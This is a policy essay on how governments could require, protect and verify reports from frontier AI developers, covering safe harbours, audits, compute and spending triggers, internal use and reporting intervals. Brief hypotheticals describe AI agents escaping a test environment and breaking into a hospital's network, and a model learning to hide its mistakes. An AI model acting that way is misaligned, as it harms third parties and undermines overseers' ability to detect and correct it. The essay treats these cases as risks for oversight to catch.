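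A study that Wei and Heim cite found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Companies may have become more careful because they knew they would have to report any breach. The drop in complaints is a benefit of compulsory reporting even if the reports contain little of interest, but it doesn't show that they were candid.

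The 2022 Act covers companies in 16 sectors, from energy to healthcare, which helps explain why the rule has taken so long. A rule for a few AI developers should be easier to write. But the company that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, so the case for protecting it is obvious. When an AI agent breaks into someone else's network, its developer is at least partly responsible, and protecting the developer may harm the victim.

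AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum have voluntarily agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has warned against confusing information sharing with incident reporting, because a system that tries to do both may be too broad to act on. The two cybersecurity laws support this distinction. Companies can share technical warnings widely and quickly, but admissions of failure should go to fewer people and usually have to be required by law.

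### How much immunity?

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a report in specified ways against the company that made it. It is the most direct way to address lawyers' caution, but how much it protects the company depends on its wording. A narrow safe harbour prevents officials and claimants from using the report itself as evidence, while a broad one protects the company from penalties or lawsuits over whatever the report describes.

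Suppose a developer reports in January that its agents sometimes escape from their test environment, but does nothing to stop them. In June, the agents break into a hospital's network. Under a broad safe harbour, the developer could argue that its January report protects it from liability. Reporting a danger would then be cheaper than fixing it, and the hospital would pay for the damage. A narrow safe harbour would stop the hospital from quoting the report, but the hospital could still use the developer's internal logs to prove negligence.

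Even narrow protection can hamper investigations. If investigators read the report and then ask for the logs, the developer may argue that the logs are protected too, because investigators would not have known where to look without the report. Legislators can settle this by allowing investigators to follow up on reports, but the more freely investigators can do so, the less the promise protects the company.

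An AI safe harbour could sensibly borrow two limits from ASRS, which excludes accidents and doesn't waive penalties for deliberate violations. It could also require the company to fix the problem within a set time, so that the January report would no longer protect the company in June if the problem remained. GovAI's suggestion of a trial is wise because there is little evidence on how much protection a large company needs before its lawyers will allow candid reports. A pilot with an end date would let officials compare the reports they receive with and without the protection.

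Developers that share safety information with one another may also want protection from competition law, and The Future Society recommends giving it to them. It should cover only safety information, because developers could otherwise use the same meetings to agree on prices or release dates.

### Keeping reports confidential

Rivals and criminals would both value a full progress update, so the British pilot would have let only a few trusted staff read one unredacted. Kolt and colleagues would go further and divide reports between agencies, sending findings on hacking to cybersecurity specialists and findings on pathogens to biosecurity specialists. Anyone who stole one agency's files would then get only part of the report. But this could hinder horizon scanning, because nobody may see all the findings together. A model slightly better at both biology and hacking might not alarm either agency.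 A small central team could read everything, but its files would then be the most attractive target for theft.

Governments can also reveal information lawfully. Freedom-of-information laws usually have exceptions for trade secrets, but a company can't be sure how officials or a court will apply those exceptions. A specific exemption gives more certainty, and California's SB 53 has one for incident reports and internal-use summaries. Such an exemption can't guarantee secrecy, because legislators may still demand documents, as an Australian senator did after the Medicare breach.

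Without the documents that the government then released, the public wouldn't know how slowly OpenAI's warning reached senior officials. A blanket exemption would protect officials from embarrassment as well as companies from theft. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting technical details but not the dates on which officials received a report and acted on it. They could also let a parliamentary committee read the full reports in private.

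### Checking what companies write

Officials who can't verify a report depend on the company's honesty, whether the report was compulsory or voluntary. As a first safeguard, a duty to report must come with a duty to test. Testing takes money and staff time, and the required tests will go out of date. Companies may also train their models to pass them. Regulators could keep some tests secret, or have AISI or CAISI repeat a few on the same model and compare the scores.

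A company could still run a test five times and report only the best result. To prevent this, regulators could make developers register each important test before starting it, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Regulators could then see which registered tests had no reported result.

Auditors can look for omissions by checking a sample of a developer's tests. Suppose a developer ran 100 dangerous-capability tests and left five out of its report. If an auditor picked 20 of the 100 at random from the company's computing records and looked for them in the report, they would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one omission. If they picked 40, the chance would be about 93%. This works only if the records are complete and nobody has altered them. It also depends on the auditor's independence, which is harder to ensure when the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

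The Italian study suggests that audits will achieve little if nothing happens afterwards. An official letter requiring a correction might be enough for a minor omission. For serious cases, Kolt and colleagues support legal sanctions for both negligent and deliberate misreporting. Penalties for negligence would encourage developers to check their figures, but might also lead lawyers to fill reports with qualifications. It would be safer to reserve large fines for deliberate false statements and omissions, and to let companies correct honest mistakes without a penalty.

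Letting developers file a short first report and amend it later, as Wei and Heim suggest for serious incidents, would also encourage candour. An engineer could then say that nobody yet knows the cause, and the company would not have to defend a premature explanation.

Employees are the best check on what companies never recorded. They may know that a manager cancelled a test because of what it was likely to show. The Future Society recommends protecting employees who report dangers before any harm has occurred, and voiding nondisclosure agreements when companies use them to prevent such reports. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) assesses the stronger incentive of paying people who reveal banks' serious breaches of anti-money-laundering rules. An AI researcher who may lose a large salary and valuable shares might need something similar. But rewards could also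 attract weak claims and tempt employees to wait until a problem is serious enough to pay well. Governments could try legal protection first and add rewards if few people come forward.

### What to compel and what to protect

Compulsion works best for facts that somebody else can check, such as how many chips a developer used, because an auditor can look at the records. Compulsion works badly for judgements. A law can require a company to forecast what its next model will do, but it can't make the forecast candid, and no auditor can prove that a researcher was more worried than the report suggested.

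| Part of a report | Should the law require it? | Protection it needs | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and hardware | Yes | Secrecy from competitors | Computing records, purchases of chips |
| Dangerous-capability tests and their results | Yes, along with the tests themselves | Secrecy, with few readers for the most dangerous details | Register of tests, sample audits, repeat tests |
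| Serious incidents | Yes | Time to correct the first account, but no immunity for the harm | Logs, victims, independent investigators |
| Near misses | Yes for a short list of serious types, otherwise no | Limits on the use of the report as evidence | Logs, employees |
| Explanations, doubts and forecasts | No | Strong limits on use as evidence, and a recipient that can't impose fines | Conversation with researchers, later events |

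Near misses are the hardest events to assign to either compulsory or voluntary reporting. GovAI wants to make reporting them compulsory, while The Future Society prefers voluntary channels for near misses and compulsory ones for severe incidents. Wei and Heim found that most existing near-miss systems are voluntary, and that experts agree they shouldn't punish people who report their own near misses. Aviation's voluntary system works partly because so many people can report the same kind of mistake. There are only a few AI developers, so one company's silence could hide most of the evidence of a new danger. This favours requiring reports of a few clearly defined events, such as a model's escape from a test environment, and inviting voluntary reports of other near misses.

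Officials could receive facts and interpretation separately. The developer would send the required facts in a standard form, signed by an executive who is liable for any statement they know to be false. Its researchers would hold protected conversations with AISI or CAISI about what the facts might mean. Companies could still coach their researchers beforehand, but officials would already have the test results and could ask about any that looked strange.

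## Which developers should report, what and when?

A reporting law needs a trigger, a measurable fact about a company or model that determines when the duty to report applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes choosing a trigger as a compromise between what deserves more scrutiny and what officials can measure. Dangerous models deserve scrutiny, but nobody can measure danger directly, so legislators have to rely on signs of it, such as the compute that went into a model, the model's test results, the size of its developer, or the developer's own use of the model.

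| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very large training runs, before they start | Efficient models, and abilities gained after training | Build on an existing model, or spend the compute on answering questions instead |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that nobody has tested for | Test less, or choose easy tests |
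| Company revenue | Companies with successful products | Rich companies that sell nothing | Delay selling anything |
| Research spending | Big developers, whatever their methods | Small companies with dangerous models | Split the spending between related companies |
| Internal use | Powerful models that the public never gets | Models still in training | Call the use research or testing |

### Training compute

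Companies plan their training compute in advance, so it can trigger a report before the model exists. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that compute is relatively easy to define and measure. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could also roughly predict a model's abilities from training resources such as compute when developers made progress mainly by training on a larger scale.

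Developers now also make progress in ways other than adding compute, so a compute threshold misses more of that progress. The lowest estimate that Barnett cites is a threefold efficiency gain each year. Even at that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the American thresholds.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that let a developer get more capability from less training compute:

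- Fine-tuning is further training on specialised data. It improves performance measurably once it uses about 14% as much compute as the original training.
- Reusing an existing model to help train a new one can cut the compute required by a factor of up to 10.
- Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again saves between 20% and 76%.
- Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can replace some of its training. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually saves a factor of about 100 in training.

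These figures are rough because most of the underlying experiments had other purposes, but they show how easily a model could fall below a threshold. A company that needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model from scratch might get a similar one for 3 × 10²⁵ by reusing an older model. Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators allow for a saving of up to a factor of 10 in such cases, which would put this model back above a threshold of 10²⁶. The correction would also catch some weaker models whose developers had saved much less compute.

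Fine-tuning is easier to deal with, since a law can add its compute to the total. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would count both the original training and any later "substantial modification", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and substantially modified with another 3 × 10²⁵ would therefore be covered.

Compute used to generate answers is much harder to include, because it depends on how people use the model after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and Britain's plans imposed no duties based on it. He still considers training compute useful for identifying models that need closer scrutiny. Officials would also have to trust the figures, because existing regimes rely on what companies report and have no independent technical way to check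 it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Over time, a fixed threshold also catches more models that are no longer advanced. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If a law instead covered models within a factor of 10 of the largest training run so far, it would catch about 14 to 16 new ones a year. However, a model that can help someone make a weapon is still dangerous after a rival trains a bigger one. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly keep secret.

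Errors of this kind matter less for reporting than for restrictions, because a company wrongly covered by a reporting law has to fill in a form, while a mistaken ban would stop it from releasing its product. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues on similar grounds that registration has little downside. It also argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well.

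### Capability and company size

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define frontier models by capability, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. A capability trigger seems more sensible because officials care about capability, but a company would come under the law only after somebody had found the capability, and could stay outside it by not looking. Developers also have most trouble judging a model's abilities during training, when a warning would be most useful.

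*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes both criticisms and proposes regulating companies instead of models. For example, the rules could cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Every covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The reports could also cover dangers that aren't specific to one model, such as poor protection of a valuable training method.

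A company might try to split its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They are more worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to companies that spend much less, and admit that they have no very good answer.

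Revenue is a worse measure than spending, because a company can train powerful models for years before it sells anything. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion that has published almost nothing about its work. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by applying its basic duties to any developer that passes the compute threshold. But its requirements for registration, audits and reports on catastrophic risks from internal use would depend on revenue as well as spending, so a company that spent $5 billion and earned nothing would be exempt from all three. California's requirement for internal-use summaries also depends on revenue.

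### Internal use

Companies often remove safeguards from the models that their own staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how they may also let those models change the company's software or start training runs. Customers and journalists don't see this happening, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls such systems the least transparent to researchers. Starting to rely on a model for real work is therefore a good reason for a company to report it, even if the company never plans to release it.

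It is hard to decide when internal use begins. A developer could describe months of routine work as testing, and may change the model every week without announcing a new version. Kwon and Casper found that the laws in California and New York leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined. They also read the EU's AI Act as covering some systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", although the Act's preamble excludes some purely internal uses of general-purpose models. A list of activities that trigger reporting would leave less room for argument. For example, a company might have to report once a model can alter the code its business depends on, or run experiments without a person approving each one.

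Spending is a good trigger for deciding which companies the law covers, because it changes slowly and an accountant can check it. Compute, internal use and test results are better for deciding when a covered company must report. A company that avoided a test would still have to file its regular updates, because its spending would keep it covered.

### Who should see what

Kolt and colleagues would give different information to governments, other developers and independent experts, depending on what each could do with it. (Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind.)

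Only governments would receive details of development and planned uses, such as a model's design, training data and hardware, and upcoming training runs. Officials need these details to prepare for new models, but a competitor could use them to copy a model. All three groups would receive test results, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. If one company's model learns to hide its mistakes, another company can check its own models for the same behaviour. An independent specialist in pathogens may notice a danger that officials would miss, and can advise them on what to ask for next.

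An incident report under this scheme would describe what the model did but not its design, training methods, compute or data. Developers would receive reports only if they also contributed them, so a company couldn't learn from its rivals' failures while hiding its own. Experts would need good information security as well as knowledge of their field.

The boundaries aren't always clear. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a method for making a model follow instructions is both a safety measure and part of what makes the model useful, so its developer may not want to share it. Their scheme also seems to share some biological findings too widely, because it would send rivals and outside experts evidence about whether a model could design an alternative to a controlled pathogen. Rivals could instead learn which test to run and which safeguard worked, without seeing what the model produced.

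### How much warning each arrangement gives

Kolt and colleagues left open when developers should report. The choice can make a difference of several months, as a hypothetical example shows.

A company starts training a model on 1 January (month 0) and begins using it internally on 1 May (month 4). On 1 June (month 5), its staff discover that the model can break into well-defended networks. The company releases the model on 1 October (month 9).

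| Arrangement | When officials hear of the danger | Notice before release |
|---|---|---|
| Event report within 15 days of the discovery | By 16 June | About three and a half months |
| Quarterly update | 1 July (month 6) | Three months |
| Early access a month before release | 1 September at the earliest | At most one month |
| Incident law | Only after a specified harm | None, if no harm occurs |

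With advance notice of training, officials would have known in December that a large model was coming, but not that it would be good at hacking. With early access, they might have had to discover the danger themselves, unless the company told them what its staff had found.

The quarterly update works well here partly because the discovery came a month before the update was due. If staff had made the discovery on 2 July, the next update would have been due on 1 October, the day of release. An event report would have reached officials by 17 July, about two and a half months before release. For a discovery at a random point in the quarter, the average wait for the next update is a month and a half, or longer if companies get extra time to file.

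Event reports have a different weakness, because the company must first decide that something has happened. Suppose a model's success rate on a hacking test rises from 20% to 35% to 50% over three quarters. Neither increase may seem to require a report on its own, but regular figures would show the trend. Americans for Responsible Innovation sensibly combines regular and event reports for automated AI research, with quarterly filings and urgent notices in between.

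Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes an additional report each time effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in efficiency) grows by a set factor. She notes that companies' own safety frameworks had scheduled tests in a similar way: OpenAI's at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Her reports would go from technical staff to the leaders of a government-run project, who could order them. A private company would have more reason to dispute how its effective compute was calculated.

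### Is every three months often enough?

One way to judge the interval is to ask how much models improve between reports. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of this measure, which requires success 80% of the time. If task length doubles every four months, then over a three-month quarter it grows by:

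2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

If a model could handle ten-hour tasks at one report, its successor would be able to handle 17-hour tasks at the next. With annual reports, the length of those tasks would grow eightfold between reports, to 80 hours.

It is uncertain how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days since 2019. At those rates, task length would grow by a factor of about 2 or 1.4 each quarter. By May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into greater danger. But on either estimate, an annual report would soon be out of date.

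Monthly reports would reduce the growth between reports to about 1.2 times but triple the paperwork. Quarterly reports with urgent notices in between seem a better compromise, and the quarterly reports can be short when little has changed. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 would have let a company simply confirm that it had nothing new to report, according to Maginative's *U.S. Commerce Department Proposes New Reporting Rules for Frontier AI Model Providers*.

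### What governments need in order to use reports

Officials can't use all of the notice in the table, because they need time to understand a report and decide what to do:

usable notice = notice before release − time to understand and decide

If that takes six weeks, the event report leaves about two months to prepare, the quarterly update leaves about six weeks, and early access leaves no time. A government that works slowly therefore needs earlier reports, though it can also gain time by working faster.

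The government first needs staff who can interpret evaluations, judging whether a 30% success rate on a hacking test is alarming and what the developer might have left out. The Institute for Security and Technology expects shortages of skilled staff and classified computing facilities to limit CAISI more than the cost of running tests. A draft federal bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI had in 2026. Because many of the best candidates would come from AI companies, the government would also need rules on conflicts of interest. Some staff need security clearances, since a finding about hacking may make sense only alongside secret intelligence.

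Those staff need reports in a common format. For a hacking test, a report might include the test's name, the number of attempts, whether safeguards were on, and how much compute the model could use per attempt. The compute limit matters because a model that fails in ten minutes may succeed in ten hours. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that someone must be able to settle disputes over what companies black out, and suggests that companies file a complete version confidentially with the regulator.

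Companies also need a single point of contact that is always staffed, unlike the public inbox that received OpenAI's warning about Medicare. One office could receive every report and forward the relevant parts to specialist agencies. Otherwise, a company whose model is dangerous in two ways has to guess which agency to tell.

Finally, a warning needs to reach someone who can act on it. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days.

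*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that this compulsory referral would cover only about five companies. Reports from other developers would go to a new under secretary with no duty to pass them on, no power to demand documents and no dedicated funding. The commerce secretary would not be required to act, even for the largest companies.

Most early warnings call for preparation rather than suspension. In the example, officials who heard in June could ask AISI or CAISI to repeat the test, warn hospitals and power companies, and help them fix weaknesses before October. A law could name the official responsible for each kind of warning and require a written decision within, say, ten days, even if the decision is to do nothing. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages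 took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

### A few companies or many?

Apart from sparing small companies the cost, the main argument for a narrow duty is that officials could give each report more attention. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American companies at the frontier. If ten companies each filed one report a quarter, officials would receive 40 a year, and a small team could read them all and call with questions. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If the law instead required quarterly reports on each of those models, officials would receive 660 a year, many of them about models that had long been overtaken.

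Some civil society groups want to go further. In *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the Canary Institute calls for the FRONTIER Act's public register to include every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue or spending. It also wants regulators to be able to lower that threshold, which the bill would only let them raise. That is reasonable because training is quickly becoming more efficient. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further still in its Recommendation 16, seeking information about everyday harms as well as catastrophes. A duty limited to severe risks would leave out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which the Institute for Security and Technology says drive most AI regulation.

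The best argument for wider coverage is that a small model can be dangerous in a narrow field. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A company could train such a model for far less than $100 million and so not appear on a list of the biggest spenders.

A wider reporting duty could vary with the size of the developer. Smaller developers could register once a year with a name, a contact, a rough compute figure and the type of model, and report serious incidents or specified dangerous capabilities if they found any. Only the largest would file full quarterly updates. Registration would also help with enforcement. Kwon and Casper note that California's law, unlike New York's, doesn't require developers to register, so the state has no official list of the companies that should be reporting to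 it.
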